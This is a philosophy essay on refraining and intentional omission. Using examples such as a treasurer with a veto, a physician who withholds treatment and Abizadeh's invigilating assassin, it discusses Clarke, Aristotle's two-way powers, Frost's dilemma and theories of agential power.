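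Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the person refrains from. Locke's man refrains from trying the door. The treasurer whose veto the members have repealed refrains from sending an objection, since she could have sent one, but she doesn't refrain from blocking the boiler, since she could not have blocked it.

### What makes not-acting intentional

Even someone who knows she can act may fail to do so without refraining from it. Deciding not to act is not enough for refraining, since a woman who decides not to take a chocolate may change her mind a minute later and eat one. Nor is a decision always necessary. In *Freedom, Responsibility, and Omitting to Act*, Clarke describes seeing a sign that warns of fresh paint. He comes to intend not to touch the paint, but he makes no decision, because he was never uncertain about what to do.

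Other philosophers have appealed to awareness. Two of the definitions that Zimmerman reviews require, roughly, that a person can do the thing, does not do it, and is aware of this. Roderick Chisholm's definition of deliberate omission requires that she consider doing it and not do it. Zimmerman objects that all of them wrongly include vacillation. Smith might be so torn that he can't make up his mind while the victims wait. He knows that he could help and isn't helping, but he has not intentionally omitted to help. A treasurer who is still comparing quotes when the seven days run out is in the same position.

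Locke seems to leave little room for people who decide neither way, since he claims that in most cases, once an action in someone's power comes to mind, he cannot avoid willing it or its opposite. But according to the encyclopedia article *Locke On Freedom*, he also came to believe that people can suspend the fulfilment of their desires, which at least allows for someone who holds off while she thinks. Clarke rejects Jean-Paul Sartre's similar claim that not choosing is choosing not to choose.

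In *Negative Agency*, Clarke looks for an intention that does some work. He suggests that a person refrains from an act at a particular time if all of the following are true:

1. She has the ability and the opportunity to do it then.
2. She believes that she can.
3. Shortly before that time, and at it, she intends not to do it.
4. Her intention prevents her from doing it, without undermining her control over whether she does.
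5. She is aware at the time that she is not doing it.

In this sense, an intention prevents an act when it interrupts a process that would otherwise have led to the act. Suppose the treasurer is drafting an objection to the boiler when she notices that the price includes ten years of servicing. She forms an intention not to object and puts the draft away. The second half of the fourth condition requires that she remain able to change her mind. This excludes freak cases, such as one in which forming the intention brings on an attack of narcolepsy and she sleeps through the deadline.

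Clarke doesn't offer these conditions as a definition, because people also refrain in other ways. Often the intention has no process to interrupt, though it may still weaken a temptation or turn the person's attention elsewhere. A walker who takes the shorter path on the left, knowing she will miss the scenery on the right, intentionally doesn't take the right-hand path, but her intention was to take the left one. Someone who made no arrangements to attend a conference can intentionally miss it without thinking about it on the day.

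### Is refraining an event?

Clarke gives conditions for when someone refrains, but they don't imply that any event is her refraining. He accepts that sometimes there is such an event, as with the mime. The mime's refraining and holding still happen at the same time and place, are equally difficult, and have the same causes and effects. A woman who distrusts her self-control might shove her hands into her pockets to keep them off the chocolates. Bruce Vermazen calls this displacement refraining, and it too involves an action. But Clarke thinks much refraining is like that of the woman whose arms simply hang at her sides.

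Myles Brand, by contrast, holds that a person refrains from an act if and only if she doesn't do it and does something else in order to prevent herself from doing it. For example, a policeman holds his arm tensely at his side so that he will not shoot a fleeing suspect. Someone who reads the paint sign and walks on does nothing to restrain herself, so the definition excludes her. The definition may also be too broad. Zimmerman repeats an example from Douglas Walton in which Smith gives his wife the keys to the liquor cabinet, then two weeks later tries and fails to break it open for a glass of sherry. Giving up the keys did prevent him from drinking the sherry, but he can hardly claim to have refrained from drinking it.

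According to Clarke's summary, Kent Bach argues that no actions are negative in any interesting sense. If he is right, we should not expect to find a separate act of refraining alongside the treasurer's cooking and sleeping in the week of the boiler.

Jonathan Payton, by contrast, identifies an omission with whatever bodily movement the person is making at the time, whether or not that movement is an action. Montminy (2020), in *Omissions and Their Effects*, defends a similar view, on which Ali's not jogging is whatever Ali is doing when she is not jogging. This avoids treating absences as strange extra things in the world. But an example from Clarke raises a problem for it. He first used the example against Fischer and Ravizza's related claim that bodily movements constitute some omissions. You promise to swim with a friend at noon but go hiking instead. At noon you meet a bear, turn round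 and run. The bear caused your running, but it did not cause you to miss the swim, and your running did not cause your friend's disappointment on the beach. Montminy replies that the apparent difference in causes and effects can be explained pragmatically, by how we use such sentences.

Bacchini takes a middle position. He holds that going to London is one specific way of not going to New York, much as being scarlet is one specific way of being red, but that the two are not identical. He extends this to sleep, so a man who decides to skip a nine o'clock film and goes to bed at eight can omit to see it by being asleep.

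Whichever of these views is correct, we still won't know whether the treasurer was paying attention. A careful treasurer and a careless one might both spend the Thursday evening peeling potatoes, so the event that is, or realises, their not objecting could be the same in both cases. For a similar reason, Kärki (2023) argues in *Explaining with Intentional Omissions* that a theory of agency centred on bodily movements is unsuitable for explaining strikes and boycotts. The strikers may be gardening, but the factory is idle because they are intentionally not working.

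Causal theorists can avoid the search for an event by separating agency from action. On this view, a person exercises agency when her reasons and intentions have their causal effect, even if no action results. The treasurer's belief that the price is fair leads her to intend not to object, and this intention cancels her inclination to send the draft. Similarly, two people who push equally hard on opposite sides of a door are both pushing, although the door stays still. This account fits the evening when she put the draft away well, and perhaps also fits laboratory subjects who cancel a movement at the last moment. It is less convincing for the years when she stayed silent with no inclination to object, because her intention had nothing to cancel.

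### A voter who never supports one party

Nora decides at thirty never to support a certain political party. She does nothing to hold herself to this, and for the next forty years she never votes for it. At some elections the idea doesn't cross her mind. Most people would say that she did this intentionally, would explain it by the reasons for her decision, and might consider it an achievement. It isn't obvious where the agency is, since she doesn't seem to have done anything.

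A sceptic would say that Nora's agency lies entirely in the decision she made at thirty. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without jumping overboard. Giving the order was his action, and staying on the ship was the result. On this view, Nora also acted only once, and any agency in her forty years of not voting for the party comes from that decision.

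But Nora, unlike Ulysses, has taken no precaution against acting. In Homer's story, Ulysses signals to the crew to untie him once he hears the song. At that moment he is like Smith attacking the liquor cabinet, since he is trying to do something and an earlier precaution is stopping him. Nora could vote for the party at any election, and nothing would stop her if she changed her mind. If anything holds her back, it is an intention she still has.

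Clarke's work on responsibility supports this answer. Some responsibility is derived from responsibility for something earlier, as when a heroin addict who can't resist injecting herself is responsible because of the choices that led to her addiction. Many philosophers think that all responsibility ultimately derives from free actions, or from acts of will such as decisions. Clarke replies with the example of the fresh paint, where he may deserve some credit for leaving it alone although he made no decision from which the credit could derive. Nora did make a decision, so her responsibility is probably partly derived, but part of it can rest on her being free at each election and still intending not to support the party.

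This leaves the years in which she feels no temptation and the intention has nothing to prevent. We could say that the intention still regulates her behaviour, because if she began to lean towards the party, it would keep her from supporting it without her having to resort to tricks. Suppose she also dislikes the party's candidates and wouldn't have voted for them anyway. To test whether the intention is in control, we imagine that the dislike is gone and ask whether the intention alone would have kept her from voting for them.

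The test gives sensible results for voters with the same record as Nora. One has forgotten her resolution and avoids the party only because she dislikes its candidates, so she fails. Another gives in one year and sets off to vote for the party, but the polling station has closed, so her record stays perfect only by luck. The test is hard to apply because it depends on what a voter would have done if tempted, and even she may not know that if the party has never tempted her.

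Nora's resolution has no exceptions, and she sees the party's name on the ballot paper. Veto holders usually need a resolution with exceptions, such as objecting only to spending that would exhaust the reserves, and someone has to notice when an exception arises. Clarke mentions a policy of leaving a pool pump running on freezing nights. A person can keep that policy but leave the pump off because they haven't noticed that it is freezing. That is an unwitting omission, and so is the silence of a treasurer who keeps her policy about the reserves but has stopped checking their level.

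### Marks of considered inaction

Kärki (2019), in *Investigating the Other Side of Agency*, warns that outside observers easily mistake intentional omissions for passivity, and argues that we should listen to the agents themselves. She also holds that an intentional omission requires metacognition about the act not done, roughly meaning that the agent monitors and regulates her own thinking about it. Locke suggests why silence is so hard to interpret. He thinks present satisfaction is enough for a person to continue as she is, but she needs some uneasiness to change. A contented treasurer will let the contracts through whether or not she has decided anything. Four signs help distinguish a decision not to act from passivity, though none is reliable alone.

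1. She was aware of the option. The vacillating Smith is aware of it the whole time and still settles nothing, so awareness is not enough. Nor does it have to last, since the person who skipped the conference need not think of it on the day. She does need to have been aware of it when she formed the intention.

2. She had a reason, and it explains why she did not act. If the treasurer forgot about the boiler file, the fair price was an excellent reason not to object, but it had nothing to do with her silence. Clarke describes a novice surgeon who intends to make a cut at once and then, through weakness of will, does nothing for a moment. She could probably name a reason for waiting, but it would not be why she waited.

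3. She would have acted if her reasons had changed enough. Fischer and Ravizza look for this sensitivity in whatever produces the person's actual bodily movement. Clarke imagines deciding not to scratch his head, after which a mad scientist sends his arm into a spasm. The spasm responds to no reasons at all, but Clarke knows that the scientist would end it as soon as he intended to scratch, so he can still be responsible for not scratching. It is the intention that has to be sensitive. Even then, a person can refrain without this mark. Nora may have vowed to ignore anything the party does in future, in which case her later votes carry out her decision but no longer express a judgement about the party as it has become.

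4. She is ready to revise her decision. Vacillating Smith is readier than anyone to change course, because he hasn't chosen one, so this mark means something only when there is a decision to reopen. It also doesn't show that she has any power. Locke's man would happily revise his decision to stay if the conversation became dull, and then he would find that he couldn't open the door.

The marks are hardest to apply to someone who decided once and has not thought about it since. Suppose the treasurer studied the accounts in her first year and decided to let through any repair costing up to a tenth of the reserves. She has never reconsidered, and in her eleventh year a gutter repair goes through. She was last aware of the option ten years earlier, but the reason she had then can still explain her silence.

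Whether the treasurer is still sensitive to new reasons depends on what would bring the matter back to mind. Clarke describes Sue, who has decided to attend a colloquium and has forgotten a conflicting commitment. As she gets up to go, her memory might have worked as it ordinarily does and brought the commitment back, and she would then have reconsidered. Clarke counts this as a passive power, because remembering something is not an action. The treasurer can have a similar power without reviewing her policy every week. If she would hear about a fall in the reserves and reconsider, her first-year decision can reasonably apply to the gutters.

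Now suppose the reserves have fallen by four-fifths and she has not asked to see the accounts since her second year. A repair that would once have cost a tenth of the reserves now costs half of what is left. She would object at once if she knew, and letting it through no longer follows from her own policy. Her decision doesn't cover this repair, and her silence about it is an unwitting omission.

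## A physician who withholds treatment

A physician examines a man with a mild fever, decides he will recover without medicine, and gives him none. She forgets about another man with the same fever, so he gets none either. By Clarke's conditions, she refrained from treating the first man and only omitted to treat the second. This leaves open whether she used her power to treat people when she refrained, or whether that power went unused in both cases.

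A physician who withholds treatment seems to leave her power to treat unused, since people use that power by treating patients, just as they use a veto by objecting. But some philosophers think that agents have two-way powers, which they can exercise either by acting or by refraining. If so, the treasurer who read the boiler contract and let it through may have used the same power that she would have used to block it. These philosophers often trace the idea to Aristotle, who thought that medical skill could work in opposite directions.

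### Fire, medicine and desire

In *Metaphysics* IX.2, Aristotle contrasts a hot thing, which can only heat, with a physician, who can use the same skill to make a patient healthy or sick. Plato had already made a similar point about arithmetic. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy*, Socrates argues in Plato's *Hippias Minor* that only an expert in arithmetic can lie about it, because the skill that lets him give the right answer also lets him give a false one.

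Aristotle's explanation is that a skill like medicine consists in knowledge, and that someone who knows what a thing is also knows what its absence would be. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, illustrates this with an ancient definition of health as a due balance of hot and wet elements in a living body. Disease is then a lack of that balance, so a physician who understands health needs no second definition to understand disease. The reverse does not hold, because a body can be out of balance in countless ways that have only their falling short of health in common. Aristotle therefore says that medicine is about health in its own right and about disease only incidentally.

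In IX.5 Aristotle asks how such a skill ever gets used. A fire next to some wax heats it if nothing is in the way. If medicine worked like this, a physician's skill would take effect whenever she was with a patient and nothing prevented her from using it. But the skill can produce either health or sickness, so she would make the patient healthy and sick at the same time, which is impossible. Favourable conditions therefore aren't enough, and something else must determine which effect the skill produces. He says that this is "desire or choice".

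In the argument, the physician can either heal or harm, but in the case of the mild fever she does neither. To harm the man she would have to do something, such as give him the wrong drug, and giving him nothing is not a milder form of that. Withholding a drug might harm a patient with pneumonia but save one who is allergic to it, so doing nothing can lead to either of Aristotle's two results.

*Accommodating the Whims of the Will?* (Schierbaum, 2026) explains that the eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian August Crusius distinguished "freedom of contradiction", the power to do something or omit it in the same situation, from "freedom of contrariety", the power to do something else instead. Aristotle's physician, who can heal or harm, has freedom of contrariety, while the treasurer, who can object or not object, has freedom of contradiction. Extending the physician example to the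 treasurer therefore requires a further argument that one power covers both doing a thing and not doing it.

### From skill to will

Philosophers took this step by turning from skills to the will. The *Introduction* follows the historian Michael Frede in tracing the idea to the Stoics of late antiquity, who saw the will as a power to make choices. Augustine adopted this idea, and medieval philosophers then described the will as a power for either of two outcomes.

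Intellectualists and voluntarists disagreed about whether the will has to follow a person's judgement. Suppose the apostle Peter is afraid and concludes that denying Christ is, all things considered, the best thing to do. Intellectualists thought he must then choose to do so, and voluntarists thought he need not. In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff quotes the voluntarist William of Auvergne, who compared the will to a king and reason to a counsellor whose advice the king may ignore.

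The voluntarist John Duns Scotus, writing around 1300, said that the will can act or not act. In his view, Peter could have chosen not to deny Christ, or could have made no choice either way. Three centuries later, Francisco Suárez called the will a free cause, "indifferent as regards operating or not operating". A definition in Thomas Reid's *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* includes the power to consider an idea or not consider it, and to prefer moving a part of the body to keeping it at rest, or the reverse.

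If the two-way power is the will, the physician clearly exercised it when she chose not to give the medicine, even though no bodily movement followed. But Scotus also allows that people can make no choice at all, so the original question arises again about the will itself. If Peter never makes up his mind, he may be using his will to hold back from choosing, or he may just not be using it.

Crusius thought that the strength of a desire depends on how vividly someone pictures its object, and that we can make the picture more or less vivid by controlling our attention. Someone who strongly craves chocolate can therefore avoid eating it by no longer thinking about it. Shifting attention in this way would count as doing something, but the account applies only to people who feel tempted, and the physician has no urge to hand out medicine.

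Most analytic philosophers neglected two-way powers in the twentieth century, although Anthony Kenny wrote about them in the 1970s. Three others revived the idea after 2000. E. J. Lowe, like the medieval voluntarists, thought that the will is a two-way power. He held that no earlier event triggers it and that a person can exercise it without any effect. Oderberg (2025), in *Action, passion, power*, finds this implausible, because people's purposes stimulate their wills. He also wonders whether a power can exist if its use has no cause and no effect. Oderberg's first objection seems right about the physician, who withheld the medicine for a reason. But Lowe's account at least allows for a decision that changes nothing.

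Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward apply the idea to agency in general. Alvarez argues that anyone who has the power to do something also has the power not to do it. Steward thinks many animals have this sort of power too.

### Frost's dilemma

Kim Frost has argued that it is hard to see how there could be a two-way power at all. Everyone can cry on a Monday or a Tuesday, but this doesn't make crying a seven-way power, so a believer in two-way powers has to say why acting and refraining are different. Applied to the physician, Frost's argument runs as follows:

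1. We distinguish powers at least partly by what they are powers to do.
2. The physician supposedly has one power that she exercises both when she treats a patient and when she refrains. Either a single description covers both exercises, or none does.
3. If a single description covers both, the power is one-way. For example, if refraining is just a special kind of acting, she simply has the power to act.
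4. If no single description covers both, she has two one-way powers, one to treat and one to refrain.
5. In neither case have we found a special kind of power that sets free agents apart from everything else.

Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, accepts that agency has only one kind of exercise, which is acting, but thinks Frost has misunderstood what the "two" in "two-way" refers to. It refers to the two ways things can go when someone has the ability and the opportunity to sing. She may sing or not sing, and only singing exercises the power. Water, by contrast, must dissolve copper sulphate placed in it under the right conditions. Steward explains that there are exactly two ways because one is the negation of the other. She thinks the possibility of not singing is what makes the singing the singer's own action.

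Steward allows that some cases of refraining are also actions. If you refrain from greeting someone in the street, for example, you may thereby snub them. But Steward avoids the dilemma by denying that people usually exercise their agency when they don't act, and that claim would have been the most useful one to a silent veto holder.

Her reply must account for radioactive atoms, which may or may not emit a particle at a given moment under identical conditions. In 2012 Steward accepted that radium therefore had two-way powers, but she now thinks this was a mistake. In her view, radium has a general power to emit particles but no power to emit one at a particular moment, because nothing about the radium explains why the emission happens then. Van Miltenburg and Ometto (2018), in *Free Will and Mental Powers*, argue instead that agents differ from other things with powers because the power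 to act must be rational as well as two-way. An ordinary power has a typical result, as when soluble salt dissolves, but the power to act has no fixed result, and a person determines what she is aiming at only in exercising it. This account fits the case better than Steward's amendment does, because the two rooms differ in that the physician reasoned about one patient and not the other.

Frost thinks that Aristotle solves the dilemma by rejecting an assumption Frost calls Canonicalism, which holds that exercising a power always means doing what it is properly a power to do. Medicine is properly a power to heal. But a physician who skilfully poisons someone also exercises her medical knowledge, because she knows which steps lead away from health by knowing which lead towards it. Healing and poisoning are exercises of one power because they draw on the same knowledge, even though only healing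 is what medicine is for.

Steward doubts that this works for other kinds of knowledge. A chemist or a French speaker can do bad things with what she knows, but it is hard to say what the "absence" of chemistry or French would be, or how anyone could work towards it. Steward also questions the first step of the dilemma. A doctor can cure malaria and so can a drug, but it isn't obvious that they have the same power just because we use the same verb.

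Even if Frost is right about medicine, the solution covers only healing and harming, and withholding medicine is neither. Schierbaum reports that, for Frost, refraining requires more than not acting, and desire plays a crucial role in it. That would distinguish a physician who holds back because she wants the man to recover unaided from one who forgets to treat him, but it would not by itself show that holding back is an exercise of medicine.

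### A slice of cherry pie

Buckareff accepts the conclusion that Frost presents as a problem in the fourth step. He thinks that people have two-way powers, but that these consist of simpler, one-way powers, roughly as a molecule can form bonds because of the powers and arrangement of its atoms. He calls two-way powers "derivative powers", a term he takes from the philosopher George Molnar.

In Buckareff's example, a dinner host offers Soren some cherry pie. Soren craves it, but he also wants to avoid needless calories. He believes that he can eat the pie or leave it, and he intends to make up his mind. Each of these states has some power to move him, and Buckareff calls the strength of that power its valence. If the pie smells wonderful, the powers that favour eating it grow stronger, and if Soren is full, the opposing ones do. He forms an intention when one side outweighs the other. While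 he is deciding, he could go either way, because he has powers directed at both outcomes. If they cancel out, he knowingly but not intentionally fails to decide, like Smith, who dithers on his porch in Zimmerman's example.

Alvarez argued that a two-way power can't be a pair of one-way powers, because one-way powers operate whenever the conditions are right, so a person with both would act and not act at once. This is a version of Aristotle's puzzle about the physician. Buckareff answers that opposing powers can weaken or cancel each other, so a person can have both without both taking effect.

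Buckareff has two complaints about theories that treat two-way powers as basic. The first is that they don't explain why a person decides as she does. Lowe dismissed the demand for a deeper explanation by comparing those who make it to children who don't know when to stop asking "why?". The second complaint is that a basic two-way power would be a non-physical property, and anything with such a property would be at least partly non-physical. Buckareff admits that his argument for this is fairly quick, and many philosophers who accept non-physical properties would resist it.

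The complaint about explanation is more convincing, but it also applies to his own account. Nobody can measure the valence of Soren's craving before he decides. If we learn which side was stronger only by seeing what he does, saying that he left the pie because that side was stronger adds little to saying that he left it.

His description of refraining is more useful. He says that when someone simply refrains from acting, her refraining manifests her power, but the power remains "at the ready" in case circumstances change. This closely fits a physician who withholds medicine and returns every hour to take the patient's temperature. It also resembles Frankfurt's driver, who is prepared to brake while he coasts.

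### What Aristotle's physician exercises

In separate papers in the special issue of *Philosophy* published in April 2026, Frost and Ian Campbell deny that Aristotle regarded voluntary action as a two-way power.

Alvarez had relied on a remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that where it is up to us to act, it is also up to us not to act. Campbell replies that Aristotle is arguing there that vice is up to us just as virtue is. That argument requires only that people, rather than nature, necessity or chance, cause their own omissions, not that acting and omitting are exercises of one power. Campbell cites Aristotle's example of a captain whose absence causes a shipwreck, and suggests that Aristotle would say the same of a captain who was on board and could have steered to safety but didn't. On this view, we could hold the treasurer responsible for a ruinous contract without saying that she used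 her veto by staying silent.

Steward took the passage about desire and choice in *Metaphysics* IX.5 as some evidence of a distinction between powers that must operate when conditions are right and powers of living things that leave open whether to act. She relied partly on a translation in which "the animal" does whatever it desires decisively. Campbell points out that the Greek has no word for "animal" there, and that the surrounding sentences are about beings that act on knowledge. Aristotle also restricts choice to adult humans. Campbell seems right about this passage, but Steward could keep her theory without Aristotle's support.

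According to the *Introduction*, Frost concedes that some texts appear to show that Aristotle believed in a two-way power for voluntary action, but argues that a close reading doesn't support this. Frost holds that Aristotle's two-way powers consist in systematic knowledge and have little to do with freedom. A physician must understand how health is connected with such things as body temperature, not just memorise a definition of it. Her knowledge then explains both her healing and her harming, so neither is accidental to her skill. Frost considers this the best account of two-way powers in Western philosophy, because later accounts tend not to explain both exercises in this way.

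Most scholars, including Frost, have thought that a physician exercises medical skill by healing or harming. Campbell argues instead that a physician exercises this skill by contemplating health or sickness, and that producing either also requires other powers, such as desire. His main evidence is that Aristotle explains why medicine concerns both health and sickness by a general principle that the same knowledge covers a thing and its opposite. Aristotle applies this principle elsewhere to purely theoretical subjects, which aren't used to produce anything.

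Campbell acknowledges evidence on the other side. Aristotle calls rational powers origins of change in something else and compares medicine with heat, whose exercise is plainly heating. Campbell answers that medical knowledge is an origin of change because it is one starting point among several. This answer is coherent, but it makes the comparison with heat less exact than it looks.

On Campbell's reading, the physician who examined the first man and gave him nothing may have exercised her medical skill as much as if she had treated him. She exercised it by thinking about his condition before deciding to withhold medicine, whereas in the next room she exercised none.

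### The unopened envelope

Suppose one treasurer reads the boiler contract, considers objecting, and lets it pass, while another leaves it unopened until the week is over. None of these philosophers discusses such a case, but their views have different implications for it.

For Scotus and Lowe, the first treasurer exercised her will when she decided not to object. The second made no decision about the boiler, but she may have decided not to open the envelope. By the definition in Reid's *Essays*, choosing not to consider something can also be an exercise of the will. If she forgot about the envelope, she did not exercise her will.

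Steward's account separates the two treasurers less. Both could have objected, and neither did. She thinks an animal settles how things go throughout its waking life, by using its powers or by not using them, and that this requires no conscious decision. So both treasurers seem to have settled that the boiler purchase would go ahead, at least if the second was awake and could have opened the envelope. The first also read and thought, which Steward can count as actions, but these were not uses of the veto. Alvarez would find it even harder to distinguish the two by what they decided, since Buckareff reports that she apparently denies that mental acts such as deciding are exercises of a two-way power.

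On Frost's reading of Aristotle, the veto isn't a two-way power, because it comes from the cooperative's rules and isn't a form of knowledge. The treasurer's understanding of finance is a better candidate, because she could use it to protect the reserves or to bankrupt the cooperative by letting the worst contracts through. The first treasurer used this understanding and the second did not. Campbell's reading gives the same result, but it would also do so for an accountant who read the contract and had no veto. It therefore shows that the first treasurer exercised a skill, but not that she exercised the power to block.

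Buckareff can say that the first treasurer's reasons for and against objecting competed until the balance favoured silence, and that her power to object remained ready to be exercised. The second treasurer had no reasons about the boiler to weigh because she hadn't opened the envelope. She had the power, since she would have weighed such reasons if she had opened it, but she did not manifest that power by refraining.

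It seems best to say that neither treasurer used her veto, but that the first used her discretion, her power to decide whether to veto. Similarly, we would ordinarily say that the physician exercised her judgement about the first man but prescribed nothing to either. Frost could reply that discretion is then a one-way power, since a single description, "deciding", covers both of its results. That may be so, but either way, only the first treasurer exercised discretion over the boiler.

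## An assassin who holds fire and a godfather who gives no orders

The treasurer made up her mind about the boiler contract after reading it. Other people decide in advance what they will do if someone else makes the wrong choice, and then nobody does. Harry Frankfurt described such a person in 1969, nine years before his paper on the coasting driver.

Black wants Jones to kill Smith but would rather not reveal this, so he waits while Jones makes up his mind. Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose the other way. If Black sees the twitch, he will manipulate Jones's brain and nerves so that Jones decides to kill Smith and does it. But Jones doesn't twitch, and he kills Smith for his own reasons without Black intervening.

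Frankfurt used the case to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided doing, and most of the debate since has been about Jones. But Black is the one who resembles a veto holder, because he can overrule Jones's decision. He has more than a veto, since he could also force a killing that Jones had decided against.

### Is Black doing anything?

Black is certainly doing something by watching, but it is less clear that he is doing anything about Smith. Di Nucci suggests in a footnote to *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that, on Frankfurt's guidance account, Black takes part even though he never steps in, because he keeps the capacity to correct or stop what Jones does. Black would then be guiding the killing much as the driver guides the coasting car.

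Di Nucci's main argument concerns the case in which Jones's face twitches and Black steps in. Frankfurt's claim that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith depends on Jones killing Smith in this case too. But once Black controls Jones's nerves, Jones can't correct or stop anything his body does. On the guidance account, the killing is then no more Jones's action than a beating is the action of a policeman's baton. If anyone kills Smith, it is Black. Since Jones had been about to do something else, it seems fair to say that he avoided killing Smith, although he couldn't save him. Di Nucci concludes that Frankfurt can't keep both the example and the guidance account, and Di Nucci would keep the account.

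A defender of Frankfurt might say that Black need not take over completely, but could act like a passenger who grabs the wheel just long enough to make the driver take an exit. Di Nucci replies that Jones was going to spare Smith and would return to that plan as soon as Black let go. Black would have to either keep intervening, which amounts to taking over, or watch in case Jones changed course, which only repeats the original case.

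This reply assumes that Jones still wants what he wanted before. If Black has changed Jones's decision, there is no particular reason to expect Jones to turn back, since people don't usually abandon a decision a moment after making it. Frankfurt also holds that a movement's causes don't settle whether someone is guiding it. So if Jones steadies his hand and follows Smith round a corner, he could be guiding the killing even if Black put the decision in his head. We might not hold him responsible, but that is a separate question from whether he is acting. The two views therefore conflict only if Black controls Jones's body from start to finish. Frankfurt's 1969 wording does suggest this, since Black's manipulation determines both the choice and the act, but his argument doesn't require it.

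The footnote about Black is harder to accept. Black meets Frankfurt's conditions better than most drivers do, because he is watching closely, is prepared to step in, and would succeed. But Jones is already guiding the killing by picking the moment and aiming the gun, and Black's readiness doesn't affect how he does either. Black did make sure that Smith would die whatever Jones decided. His case is confusing because a person who makes sure of something usually also brings it about, but Black didn't bring about Smith's death.

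### Three tests for power

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, distinguishes ensuring an outcome from causing it. He starts from the idea that an agent's power is her capacity to obtain what she might want, so she can cause an outcome without exercising power. A man who takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and is robbed because a thief sees it, helps cause the robbery but exercises no power over the thief. If he were an undercover police officer trying to catch the thief, the same gesture would be an exercise of power, because he would want the robbery to happen.

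Abizadeh calls this the welcome test. For something that has already happened, the test is whether the agent favoured the outcome, and for a power she holds now, it is whether the outcome would come about if she favoured it. She need not welcome the power itself. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he had it, because he would have got his way if he had insisted.

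What Abizadeh calls agential power must pass two more tests. The intentional action test requires that the outcome come about through something the agent intentionally does. The linkage test requires that the agent's favouring the outcome help to explain the intention behind the action. Usually it does so because the agent intends the outcome, but Abizadeh gives an exception. In an imagined Roman comedy, a household god turns a master's cruelty to his slave into kindness, and his kindness into cruelty. Once the master notices, he treats her well whenever he wants her to suffer. His desire for her suffering explains why he intends to treat her well, even though he does not intend the suffering itself.

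The linkage test is also easier to pass than it sounds. Abizadeh thinks that a senior civil servant who cares only about following correct procedure still exercises power over the many lives her decisions affect. She wants her decisions to take effect, whatever the results, and this helps explain why she makes them. By the same reasoning, a treasurer who blocks every contract with fewer than three quotes exercises power over what the cooperative buys, even if she doesn't care what it buys. Whether she also exercises power by letting a contract through depends on whether a person can pass the intentional action test by not acting.

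### Holding fire

Abizadeh argues that she can, using cases of people who act too late. In one, several people want a sleeping man dead before sunrise, but from where they are, none of them can tell whether he is asleep or already dead. One assassin has resolved to shoot him at three o'clock no matter what. A rival kills him at half past two, and the first assassin shoots his corpse at three. Her shot does not cause his death, but she has ensured that he will be dead by sunrise, because she would have killed him at three if the rival hadn't.

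To make this precise, Abizadeh uses a test from legal theory. Something passes the test if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The test was designed for cases with more causes than the outcome needed. Suppose three men push a car over a cliff with a victim in the boot, and any two of them would have been strong enough. No man's push was necessary or sufficient by itself, but each was a necessary part of a sufficient pair, so each man helped to kill the victim. The late shot also passes, because it would have been enough by itself. Since it plainly caused nothing, Abizadeh concludes that causing an outcome requires a further condition, but that passing the test is enough for what he calls effecting one.

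Abizadeh then describes an assassin who never fires. The assassin knows that a rival plans to kill the same victim by three in the morning but doubts that the rival can do it. He watches in secret, intending to shoot if the victim is still alive at three and to hold his fire otherwise. The rival succeeds, and the assassin holds his fire. Abizadeh calls this invigilation and counts it as an exercise of agential power. The assassin had a conditional intention, meaning that he intended to act if and only if a certain condition was met, and he carried it out by holding his fire.

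One objection is that the assassin could not have ensured that he himself killed the victim, because his rival might have killed the victim first. Abizadeh agrees, but says this matters only if the assassin wanted to be the killer. A farmer who will switch on her rainmaking machine if the sky stays clear has ensured that her fields get rain today, but not that she makes it rain. She probably doesn't mind if the rain falls without the machine.

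Abizadeh seems right that the assassin exercised power, but it is odd to locate that power in holding fire. The late shot was a real event and could belong to a set of actual conditions, whereas the invigilator's shot never happened. His loaded gun, his watch on the room and his intention to shoot at three if necessary did exist, and they were enough to ensure that the victim would not live much past three. His stillness added nothing, because he would have been just as still if he had fallen asleep over the rifle at midnight, and the victim's death would then have depended entirely on the rival.

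Clarke, who doubts that refraining is always an action, might also say that the assassin's holding fire, like the woman's leaving the chocolate alone, need not be an action. Abizadeh could accept this with little change to the theory by letting intentional omissions pass the second test along with intentional actions. The assassin would still be exercising agency, because he is keeping watch and his intention settles what he will do when the time comes.

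This account also gives a better answer about the boiler than the guidance account did. An invigilator ensures an outcome that would have come about whether or not he had to step in, such as the death of the assassin's victim. The treasurer who reads each contract and intends to object to any bad one ensures, if her judgement is good, that the cooperative doesn't sign a bad contract. She doesn't ensure that it gets a boiler, because she could not have revived the plan if the board had dropped it. So she can take some credit for eleven years without a ruinous contract, but she did not make the cooperative's two hundred purchases.

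### A godfather whose henchmen guess

In Abizadeh's other main example, a mafia godfather does nothing. A police officer is building a case against him, but he doesn't know about it. His henchmen know his aims well enough to guess what he would want, and they kill the officer without telling him. They would try to bring about whatever he wanted.

The killing passes the welcome test both ways, because it serves the godfather's ends and his henchmen would have acted differently if his preferences had been different. But nothing he intentionally did brought it about. Abizadeh therefore says that the godfather did not exercise power over the officer's fate, but that he had and wielded what Abizadeh calls elicitory power, which gets an agent the outcomes she favours without any intentional action of her own. The godfather's preferences caused the killing through his henchmen's understanding of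 them, whereas the assassin exercised power without causing anything.

The henchmen's reason for guessing matters. In Abizadeh's first version, they are afraid the godfather may kill them if they let him down. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Before a power holder has done anything, people adjust to what they expect her to do. Legislators, for example, may change a bill when they expect a president to veto it.

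Abizadeh argues that this vengeful godfather isn't exercising power now, even if he earned his reputation by violence. He exercised power then, and now benefits from having done so. A reputation also may not come from a person's own past conduct. For example, a government may keep taxes low because it expects the owner of a giant corporation to move the company abroad if taxes rise. It can expect this without having seen him do it before, because it knows how people in his position generally respond to taxes.

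A second objection is that the godfather is really an invigilator, who intends to punish his men if they fail. Abizadeh concedes that a godfather with this standing intention would be exercising agential power. But another godfather might never have considered what he would do if his men betrayed him. He is disposed to take revenge, meaning that he would do so if betrayed, but he has not decided to.

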